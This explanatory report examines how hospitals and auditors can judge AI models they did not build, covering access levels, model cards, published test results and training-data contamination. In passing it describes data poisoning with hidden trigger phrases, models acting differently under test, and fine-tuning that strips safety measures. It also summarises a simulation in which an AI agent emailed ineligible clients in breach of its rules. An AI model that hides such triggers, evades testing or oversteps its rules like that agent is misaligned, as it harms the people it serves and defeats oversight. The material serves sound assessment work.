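# What a deployer or auditor needs to know to assess an AI model it did not build

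## Who has to judge a model they did not build, and what can they be given?

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts on example data until the model gives useful output. Few organisations train their own. A hospital, bank or ministry usually buys access to a model, or buys a product that contains someone else's model, and then has to decide whether it is safe to use. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and holds its weights and training records. A downstream party is anyone who must judge the model without having built it.

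Hospitals already routinely have to judge models they did not build. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and that 80% of those had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 74% said they checked models for bias, but only 57% did so for all or most of their models. These figures are self-reported and concern risk scores and similar tools more than language models. In England, the National Health Service's buying rules call for evidence of safety and effectiveness but do not require full disclosure of datasets, training procedures or model architecture. Hospitals therefore depend largely on evidence from the manufacturer, as *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* (Dambha-Miller,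 Smith and Michels, 2026) points out.

### The parties, and a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a language model (a model that reads and writes text) to sort patients' messages by urgency, so that a message about chest pain reaches a nurse before a request for a sick note does. The developer trained the model for general use and has probably never seen a message from this hospital. A software company builds the sorting product on top of a model it chooses from several developers, writes the model's standing instructions and connects the product to the patient record. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a particular setting. An auditor is an outside party that tests a claim about the model for someone else's benefit.

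These parties need different things from the same model. The software company can often manage with a comparison, since it only has to know which available model does the job best. The hospital has to decide whether to use the product at all and how much a nurse must still read, so it needs an absolute measure of how well the product works on its own patients. An auditor has to decide whether to vouch for a claim that strangers will rely on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes external auditors, who are hired by the organisation under audit, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, who are not. An external auditor's contract sets the scope of the audit. A third-party auditor who never notifies the company isn't bound by such a contract, but usually gets very little access.

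The system being judged also changes along the chain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings around a model that can change its behaviour without changing its weights: standing instructions, input and output filters, tools, memory, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. The developer's test of the bare model is therefore evidence about only part of what the hospital will run.

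*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to the hospital's. Three physicians labeled 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, without seeing any AI output. They found a hazard in 165 messages, about 8%. The researchers then ran the messages through several tools, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For use without a physician, they had required a tool or combination of tools to catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly pass at least 80% of harmless messages. None met both requirements, and the best balanced single tool reached about 59% on each. A workflow backed by clinicians caught 94% of hazards, but only by raising 878 alerts per 1,000 messages, so it saved the clinicians very little reading.

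Those models are no longer the newest, so their scores will become outdated, but the comparison of test material should stay useful for longer. Colloquial language appeared in 59% of real messages and 20% of the 41 scenarios scripted by physicians, so a good score on scripted cases may not carry over to the messages patients actually send.

### What a developer can hand over

Documentation is the easiest thing for a developer to provide. A model card is the developer's published description of a model, its intended uses, tests and limits; longer versions are called system cards. Test results may appear there or in a separate report. Clinical users mostly ask for this kind of information. In the interviews for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study from the European CAIDX network, they wanted to know what a tool is for, how accurate it is, what data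 it learned from, how the vendor validated it and where it fails. An answer that the hospital cannot check is an assurance, which is a statement by the developer that the assessor simply relies on.

Query access is only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. It usually comes through a programming interface, so the hospital can run thousands of old messages through the model overnight and compare the answers with what its nurses decided. Some developers also show the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, though that text may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

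Behind each word of output there are numbers. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token *i* that could come next it computes a raw score, the logit *zᵢ*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

*T*, the temperature, sets how much randomness enters the choice; as it approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The log-probability is the logarithm of *pᵢ*. The model may label two messages "routine", one with a probability of 0.99 (log-probability −0.01) and the other with 0.51 (−0.67). With query access alone, the hospital sees only the same label twice, but with log-probabilities it can also see that the second label had only about an even chance of being chosen.

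Fine-tuning access is the ability to train the model further on one's own examples. The developer can offer it without releasing the weights by running the training on its own machines. A hospital might use it to adapt the model to local language. An auditor would use it to look for abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites several experiments in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

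Someone who holds the weights can also read the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input, and compute the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. Gradients indicate which changes to an input are likely to bring the model closer to failing, so finding inputs that make it fail takes less guesswork.

Assessors can be given different levels of access to a model's training data, the material it learned from. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a range from the complete dataset to a few summary facts, with an intermediate option that lets a researcher check whether a given passage is in the data.

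Casper and colleagues sort all this into groups that much of the later literature has taken up.

| Access | What the auditor can reach | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks borrowed from other models |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as output probabilities or certain activations | All of that, plus attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
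| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no means of copying the weights | Gradient-based attacks, study of the internals, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The whole system, weights included | The same, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details, the developer's own findings | Scrutiny of methods and data, better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds of access. A hospital with a trial account and a model card has black-box access and a little outside-the-box access. A researcher who downloads an open model may have all its weights but know nothing about its training data.

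Authors disagree about what "grey-box" access means. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, describes the typical grey-box party as an enterprise that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not the weights or training data. Our hospital would fit that description. By the definitions of Casper and colleagues, the same hospital, with the same files, has black-box access plus deployment details. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for Europe's code of practice. It puts reasoning traces under black-box access and log-probabilities under grey-box access, and treats the time allowed for testing separately. A contract that promises "grey-box access" is therefore unclear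 unless it lists what that access includes.

### How much is enough?

The phrase "minimally sufficient access" comes from Bucknall and Trager's study and means the least access with which an outside researcher can still do the work. The researcher needs at least this much, and the developer, who worries about theft and misuse, has a reason to give no more.

To find out where that point lies, Bucknall and Trager coded 66 AI safety papers by the access each had used and interviewed 12 researchers. The access needed varied with the research question. Measuring what models do mostly required querying them, preferably with fine-tuning as well, while explaining their internals required nearly full access. The counts are weaker evidence than the interviews, since a paper's methods reflect the access its authors had, and 32 of the 66 papers studied models built by the authors' own organisations.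 The interviews also revealed that researchers with plenty of queries often could not explain their results because they did not know how the developer had trained the model. One researcher had based explanations on the assumption that a model had gone through a particular kind of training on human feedback, and learned after publication that it had not.

Cen and Alur argue that an audit requires at least query access. Models with the same training data or the same architecture can behave quite differently, so evidence about a model has to come from the finished model itself. Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not sufficient for a rigorous audit. Both can be right, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, find that the access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is for.

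Cen and Alur formalize this dependence by treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They use *g*(*f*) for the amount by which a model *f* breaks a requirement, so the model complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For a hospital that will accept an error rate of 2%, *g*(*f*) is the error rate minus 0.02. The auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. If the auditor presumes compliance, the developer gains nothing by disclosing more, because weak evidence leaves the presumption in place. A hospital has good reason to presume non-compliance instead, since errors could harm patients, and the developer must then produce the evidence to overturn that presumption. The auditor must also set a tolerance, which is the accepted probability of abandoning a true presumption, and state assumptions about how the evidence was produced, for instance that the test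 messages are a random draw from the real ones. Without these assumptions, nobody can calculate how often the audit would reach the wrong verdict, or therefore judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

An assessment also depends on whether the assessor assumes that the developer or the model may be misleading them. A developer might publish only its favourable results, or give testers a better model than customers get. A model might behave differently when the input looks like a test. Either can happen without the other. For example, an honest developer can unknowingly pass on results that its model produced only under test conditions. Cen and Alur leave manipulation largely to future work. Brundage and colleagues account for it in their scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors largely trust the company's statements, and at the next they still assume that the company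 is not actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception.

The minimum is the least information that supports a stated claim at a stated confidence, under a stated assumption about whether the developer or the model may mislead. If any of these changes, so does the minimum. Three claims that a salesman might make to the hospital illustrate this.

**"The average error rate is below 2%."** An error here is any message that the tool labels differently than a panel of physicians would. (The 2% figure is illustrative; the best balanced tool in Basu and colleagues' study got about 41% of messages wrong.) Query access is enough to test this claim if the hospital draws messages at random from its own archive and neither the developer nor the model misleads it. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.98ⁿ, which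 falls below 5% at *n* = 149. So 149 messages without an error establish the claim at 95% confidence, and 228 establish it at 99%. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would usually fail this test by making at least one mistake. It would pass about four times in five if the hospital used 1,000 messages and allowed up to 12 errors.

The hospital can do this without the model's weights or training data, but it needs physicians to label the messages. It should also examine the claim itself. A 2% error rate on Basu and colleagues' 2,000 messages means 40 errors. If all 40 fell among the 165 hazards, the tool would miss nearly a quarter of the dangerous messages and still satisfy the claim. If the developer might mislead the hospital, the hospital also needs evidence that the model it tested is the one it will keep receiving.

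The claim that **"errors do not fall more heavily on one group"** is incomplete until someone specifies which groups and how large a difference counts. It then becomes a claim about rates, which queries can settle in principle. In practice, the hospital may have too few patients from some groups. The 1,679 people in Basu and colleagues' test set included 30 Asian patients and 19 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. At a hazard rate of 8%, 30 messages would contain about two or three hazards, and even if the model made no errors on all 30, its true error rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. The hospital would have to collect more messages from these groups, with reliable records of who sent each one, because deeper access to the model would not supply them.

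Information from the developer matters more once the hospital finds a gap and wants to know why. Dambha-Miller and colleagues recall a commercial risk score that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past health care spending as a stand-in for need. Correcting this raised the share of Black patients eligible for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. An outsider could have measured the disparity from the scores and the patients' records, but could trace its cause much more easily if they knew what the developer had trained the model to predict.

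**"The model has no hidden behaviour."** Suppose a model labels any message containing one particular phrase as routine, whatever else the patient writes. If the phrase never occurs in the archive, testing 149 archived messages will not reveal this, and neither will testing a million. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries to a black-box system guarantees nothing without further assumptions. The estimate of the average error rate relied on the assumption that future messages resemble past ones. That assumption does not help here, because the claim covers inputs that nobody has sent yet. Sampling is also less reliable if the model can recognise a test.

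Access to a model's internals offers another kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might slant its answers to suit a user's politics. Examples of even-handed answers are weak evidence that it doesn't. Showing that the model's activations carry no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence. But they also say that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem, so even with the weights, an auditor could not certify the salesman's sentence as it stands. An auditor can certify only that a team with a given kind of access looked for a given behaviour for a given number of weeks and did not find it.

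Even that costs more than most hospitals could spend on one product. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level, which cannot detect intentional concealment, and several million dollars a year at the levels meant to detect it. In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. For claims of this kind, a hospital will mostly read an audit that someone else commissioned, and it needs to check what access the auditors had and whom they chose to trust.

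## What do model cards and published test results tell a deployer?

Few hospitals will commission an audit of a language model, but any hospital can read what the developer has published about it. This is usually a model card or system card, along with test scores from the developer and outside testers. Some questions can be settled from these documents alone. For example, if the terms of use forbid medical triage, the hospital can rule out the model for that use. The documents are much less useful for estimating how often the model will miss an urgent message from one of the hospital's own patients.

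### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document, meant to accompany every released model, with nine parts: basic details such as the developer and version, intended use, factors that might affect performance, the choice of measures, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. For a hospital, the most useful idea in the proposal is still that developers should report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups, because a model can do well on average and badly for, say, older women.

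*Model Cards for Model Reporting* gives two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, each built for a single task. A general-purpose language model has thousands of possible uses, so its documentation is longer. The system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

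A deployer first needs to know which product the results describe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model that the company releases with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen for forbidden content. A hospital that bought Fable could not assume that a Mythos score applied to Fable, particularly on medical questions close to a blocked topic.

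Even a card of this length leaves a lot out. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose the June models' parameter count (the number of weights), architecture, training data or training methods. Whether such gaps matter depends on how the buyer wants to use the model. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, argue for starting with the use and only then deciding which risks to examine. A model that occasionally invents part of a summary poses little risk when it summarizes a film review, but a serious one when it summarizes a contract for a lawyer. The table below applies this idea to the hospital's message-sorting tool.

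| Item in the card or the documents around it | Could it change the hospital's decision? |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | Yes. A ban on medical triage rules the model out. |
| How long the developer keeps customers' data | Yes, if the period conflicts with the hospital's duties of confidentiality. |
| The version tested and the version on sale | Yes. If they differ, the scores describe another product. |
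| Requests that the safeguards block or pass to another model | Yes, if ordinary patient messages set them off. |
| Errors by language, age or ethnic group | Yes. A large gap could make the tool unsafe for some patients. |
| Notice before the developer changes or retires a version | Yes. The hospital has to retest after each change. |
| Scores on general knowledge, coding or mathematics | Rarely. They help to draw up a shortlist. |
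| Size, architecture and training data | Rarely by themselves. They may help to explain a failure later. |
| Tests of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks | Rarely for this use, though they matter to governments and the public. |
| Energy and water used in training | Not on grounds of safety. |

Mowshowitz mentions two facts about Fable 5 that belong near the top of such a list. Customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, and the safeguards routed a broad range of biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Patients often write to the hospital about infections. If their messages triggered the safeguards, Opus 4.8 would sort those messages, and Fable 5's scores would not apply to them.

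### How complete the documents are

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) by Weixin Liang and colleagues, analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The site hosts models from hobbyists as well as companies, so the findings describe developers in general more than the few firms a hospital would buy from.

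*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly survey of large firms, scored 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build on. Of the 100 points, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and oversight afterwards. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised their totals by almost ten points on average.

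The 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The drop from the previous year's average of 58 is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers changed most of the items, and 55 of the 100 were entirely new. Individual cases are better evidence, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Disclosure was lowest for the properties of the training data (15% of the available points), how much people use the model and for what (25%), computing power (26%), and which products and customers depend on the model (29%).

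A hospital should not choose a supplier by its total, because a company earns the same point for disclosing its water consumption as for testing risks before release. The individual items are more useful. Wan and colleagues' counts include these:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use and a log of changes | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, run before release and published with it | 4 |
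| Tests of how well its protective measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

Overlap between test questions and training data matters because the model may have memorised the answers. Six of the 13 companies disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so their customers could have trouble finding out whether the model they are running is still the one they tested.

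The survey covered the companies' main models as of May 2025, and most of them have since released newer ones. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release, and again finds uneven progress. It also observes that, under voluntary commitments and recent laws, information is increasingly shared through private channels, where a hospital will not see it.

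### What a score needs beside it

If a model card lists a score of 92% on a medical triage test, a hospital needs at least six more facts before it can use that score.

- The exact model version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the wrong model name on figures in three sections until the company corrected them two days after publication.
- The prompts and tools. A model that could look up medical guidelines during the test may do worse in a product that has no search function.
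- The elicitation effort, which is the prompting, tools or training that testers used to bring out what the model can do. Too little effort makes a capable model look weak. A great deal of effort may produce a score that the hospital cannot match on cheaper settings.
- The number of trials, and how the testers counted them. If a model solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts, it solves it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Either number could appear in a card as "the score".
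- The uncertainty. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), if the questions are a random sample of the task. On a 33-question test, a score of 70% has a margin of about 16 percentage points either way.
- Whether the safeguards were on. A low score on a dangerous task with safeguards on may only mean that the model refused to answer, and people often find ways round refusals. For the hospital the opposite error is more likely: a triage test with the safeguards off would not reveal that the finished product refuses to handle some messages.

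McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned requirements like these into a 28-item reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The standard applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly simple to extend to other fields. Developers following the standard also provide an example question, a point of comparison such as human experts' scores, and a statement of which results would have led them to a different conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

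*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports that were among the most detailed available in spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were at least partly covered somewhere in the three reports, and eight were fully covered. Coverage was much lower for individual tests. Even counting partial coverage, the Opus 4 report covered at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of what would have proved its conclusions wrong.

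Test format alone can hide an improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and scored close to them on the other three.

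*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, much larger and cruder count. It covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, sorted into 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring rule. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, usually the temperature or the maximum length of the answer. On 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

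Some of this gap may arise because the collection draws partly on leaderboards (public ranking tables), and a setting missing there could still appear in the developer's own document. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the project's live website, covers 134,652 combinations and reports that 78% have something missing. This lower figure comes from a different set of results, so it doesn't necessarily mean that reporting has improved.

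Published audits also have gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every audit report disclose the auditors' access, expertise, selection and pay, the evaluation's scope and methods, and any independent review. They also want auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine points, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information).

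The reports averaged 1.30 on limitations and 1.25 on scope, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on the integrity of the process, which includes how auditors were selected and paid. Staufer and colleagues judged only whether a report addressed each point, so an admission that nobody had reviewed the work would have earned full marks on that point. None of the 20 reports specified when its findings would go out of date, for example after further training of the model or a change in how people use it, so a hospital reading an audit a year later has to judge for itself whether the findings still apply.

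### Why a sound score may not carry over

A score can come with all these details and still mislead a deployer, because it is an average over somebody else's cases. Suppose cases of type *k* make up a share *wₖ* of the test, and the model gets a fraction *aₖ* of them right. The score is then

*S* = Σₖ *wₖaₖ*

The same model can get a different overall score at a deployer's hospital because the mix of messages is different. Suppose a model were right on 95% of messages in standard language and 75% of colloquial ones (both figures are illustrative). It would score 91% on Basu and colleagues' scripted scenarios, 20% of which are colloquial, and 83% on their real messages, 59% of which are colloquial. Its error rate would nearly double even though the model hadn't changed. The hospital can recalculate the score for its own mix if the model card gives results by type of message, but not if it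 gives only an overall score.

Developers sometimes deliberately test models on hard cases. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card use conversations that earlier models had not handled well, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. These rates can help a reader compare models on the same tests, but they do not show how often ordinary conversations will go wrong.

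Reweighting also assumes that the model's accuracy on each type of case stays the same in the new setting, and that both sides agree on what counts as a correct answer. Either assumption can be wrong. The best-known example in medicine is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold the model with its software, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

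Epic had reported a discrimination of between 0.76 and 0.83. Discrimination here is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not:

AUC = P(score with sepsis > score without sepsis)

with ties counting as half. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, in which they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They measured a discrimination of 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, or 67%. Only 843 of the flagged stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

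A different mix of patients could explain part of the drop in discrimination, and so could a different definition of when sepsis begins. A lower rate of sepsis in Michigan could not explain it alone, because discrimination measures how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above patients without it, which does not depend on how common sepsis is. In 2022 the medical news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

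Wong and colleagues needed only the model's scores and the hospital's own records for their test, not the weights or training data. Other hospitals with the same product could have run a similar test. The Michigan results do not establish how well the model worked elsewhere, just as Epic's figures had not established how well it would work in Michigan.

How a deployer uses a model can matter as much as which patients or customers it serves. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a small asset management firm in Hong Kong that uses an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) to email quarterly updates to clients. The firm could lawfully email only existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main comparison, 14 of the 415 records in its database met all three conditions. The agent's standing instructions stated these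 conditions in 15 runs, and in another 15 they mentioned only that the agent helps with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then complained six times about the low number of recipients but never told the agent to break a rule.

The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the conditions were written down and in 13 of 15 when they were not. (The abstract gives 2 instead of 4, a figure from runs with only three complaints.) If the written conditions made no difference, a gap this wide would occur about once in 400 such comparisons. In the worst run, the agent wrote to 220 people. The emails were well written and accurate, so a compliance officer reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The agent's behavior also varied with the contact list. With one version it respected consent but ignored the investor condition, and with another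 it ignored consent in all 15 runs.

Voroshilov's experiment hardly varied the model, so it cannot support the conclusion that the choice of model mattered far less than how the firm deployed it. Nearly all the runs used a DeepSeek model, and the only comparison was two shortened runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the same failure appeared. The firm was also fictional, and Voroshilov judged the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI governance.

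The narrower result is still useful to the hospital because the same model, with the same data, broke the rules three times as often when its instructions left them out. Developers usually specify the task precisely when they test a model, so the hospital should ask for test results from the finished product, with the software company's instructions in place, as well as the developer's scores for the model alone.

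### The objection that cards are marketing

A sceptic might advise the hospital to ignore model cards, because the developer writes the card, chooses the tests and profits from the sale. Consistent with this suspicion, Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published capability tests, which help to sell a model, but only four published timely risk tests, which could expose a company to lawsuits. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies that tried several variants of a model to do well on a benchmark, or compared their model with outdated scores for its rivals. They also cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

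Developers publish some results that make them look worse. In its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an overseer would find it harder to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. But a reader cannot tell from one unfavourable result how many others the developer withheld.

A standard format makes some omissions visible. When each developer picks its own headings, a reader may not notice that the number of trials is missing. On a fixed form that space would be blank, and a buyer can compare the blanks across suppliers and ask about them. Companies also find it harder to argue that nobody could reasonably publish an item when a competitor has published it. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Secrecy is sometimes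 justified, for example about security weaknesses. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends sharing such details with auditors and keeping the rest of the documentation public.

Forms also take work to complete, and Reuel and colleagues point out that developers have seldom adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Their own system therefore draws most of its entries from existing records. Forms also can't prevent false entries. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could complete all 28 items for a badly designed test.

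To find out whether a result is right, someone else has to measure it. SecureBio publishes its own assessment alongside the developer's report where disclosure is appropriate, so that the developer cannot present the findings out of context. It also publishes corrections and forbids developers to train on its tests. Repeated measurements often disagree. Reuel and colleagues were able to compare several organisations' results on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the results differed by more than their 5% threshold. Different settings and chance can cause such gaps without any dishonesty, but a buyer who had seen only one score would not have known the result was in doubt. In their collection, 98.2% of the pairs of model and test had results from only one party. A hospital considering a message-sorting product will rarely find a second result for its own setting unless it produces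 one itself.

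## What does documentation of the training data add?

Two organisations can independently measure the same score on a public test and both be wrong about the model if its training data included the test's questions and answers. The hospital cannot detect this from the score, so it needs information about the training data. A developer can provide a prose summary, a structured document such as a datasheet, or a way to search the data and run tests on it.

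### Summaries, datasheets and searches

A prose summary lists the broad sources of the data, such as public web pages, licensed books and text written by other models. European and Californian law now requires many developers to publish one. A hospital can use it to spot an obvious mismatch, such as when nearly all the text is in English but many of its patients write in Polish. But a summary rarely shows whether the model was trained on a given set of test questions, because "public web pages" may or may not include a published medical test.

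*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that the creators of a dataset answer a fixed list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. The idea comes from electronics, where each component has a datasheet describing its properties. A reader can then find out, for instance, whether the people in the data consented or whether some groups hardly appear. The creators of a few thousand labeled X-rays can answer from their own knowledge, but nobody can read the trillions of words from the web used to train a language model, so many of the answers have to come from software that counts and classifies text.

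Wan and colleagues found in their transparency index that training data is among the topics companies disclose least, and they ask for a modern equivalent. The items they ask for include the size of the data, its mix of languages and subjects, and the five main sources of each kind of data (public, licensed, synthetic, written for the purpose, or taken from users).

An assessor who can search the training data doesn't have to rely on the developer's description of it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents that were not in the training data of the language model OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo 2, publishes that data, so the researchers could search all 8.3 tebibytes of it for passages of 40 or more words that matched their candidate documents. They found and replaced 156 overlapping documents, which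 no summary or datasheet would have identified.

| Question | Prose summary | Datasheet | Search over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the test questions in the training set? | Rarely | Only if the developer checked and recorded the result | Yes for exact copies; rewording and translation make copies harder to find |
| Which languages and groups have little coverage? | The main languages at best | Yes, if it gives counts | Yes, where the text shows the language or group |
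| Does the data include personal or copyrighted material? | Broad categories | Sources, licences and consent | Yes for a particular book or record, though not whether the use was lawful |
| Could someone have tampered with the data? | No | Who collected and edited it, and so who had the chance | Can find suspicious patterns but cannot rule out others |

Thin coverage in the training data is a reason to test more, but it doesn't by itself show that the model performs badly. The smallest version of OLMo 2, which has a billion weights, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. A language that made up 0.1% of such a dataset would still contribute 4 billion tokens, which may or may not be enough for the model to learn to understand a patient's description of chest pain. The hospital can find out by testing the model on messages in that language.

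Ordinary testing may miss tampering such as *data poisoning*, which means planting examples in the training data to change what the model learns. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) lists it among the attacks to which large training sets are exposed. An attacker could, for example, teach the model to treat any message with a particular phrase as routine, a hidden rule of the kind that tests on archived messages miss. A program that searches the training data for phrases that always come with the same label might find the planted examples. In one experiment with a planted behaviour, screening the training data revealed what queries had missed. Screening could still miss a subtler attack that left no pattern anyone thought to look for.

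### How seen questions inflate a score

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in the training data. It usually happens without dishonesty. Someone publishes a test with its answers, other people copy it to forums and code repositories, and the developer's software collects those pages. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the collected text, including the answers. When a tester later asks one of these questions, the model may answer correctly without being able to solve a new question of the same kind.

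Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model saw 200 of them in training. It gets 95% of the seen questions right and 60% of the unseen ones:

- seen: 200 × 0.95 = 190 correct
- unseen: 800 × 0.60 = 480 correct
- reported score: (190 + 480) / 1,000 = 67%

The score is 7 percentage points above the 60% that the hospital should expect on new questions. Contamination adds *c*(*a*ₛ − *a*ᵤ) to a score, where *c* is the share of test questions that were in the training data, and *a*ₛ and *a*ᵤ are the model's accuracy on seen and unseen questions. Here that is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07. A rival model that scored 65% without contamination would rank lower despite being more accurate on new questions. The margin of error for 67% on 1,000 questions is about 3 points either way, so the range of 64% to 70% excludes the expected 60%.

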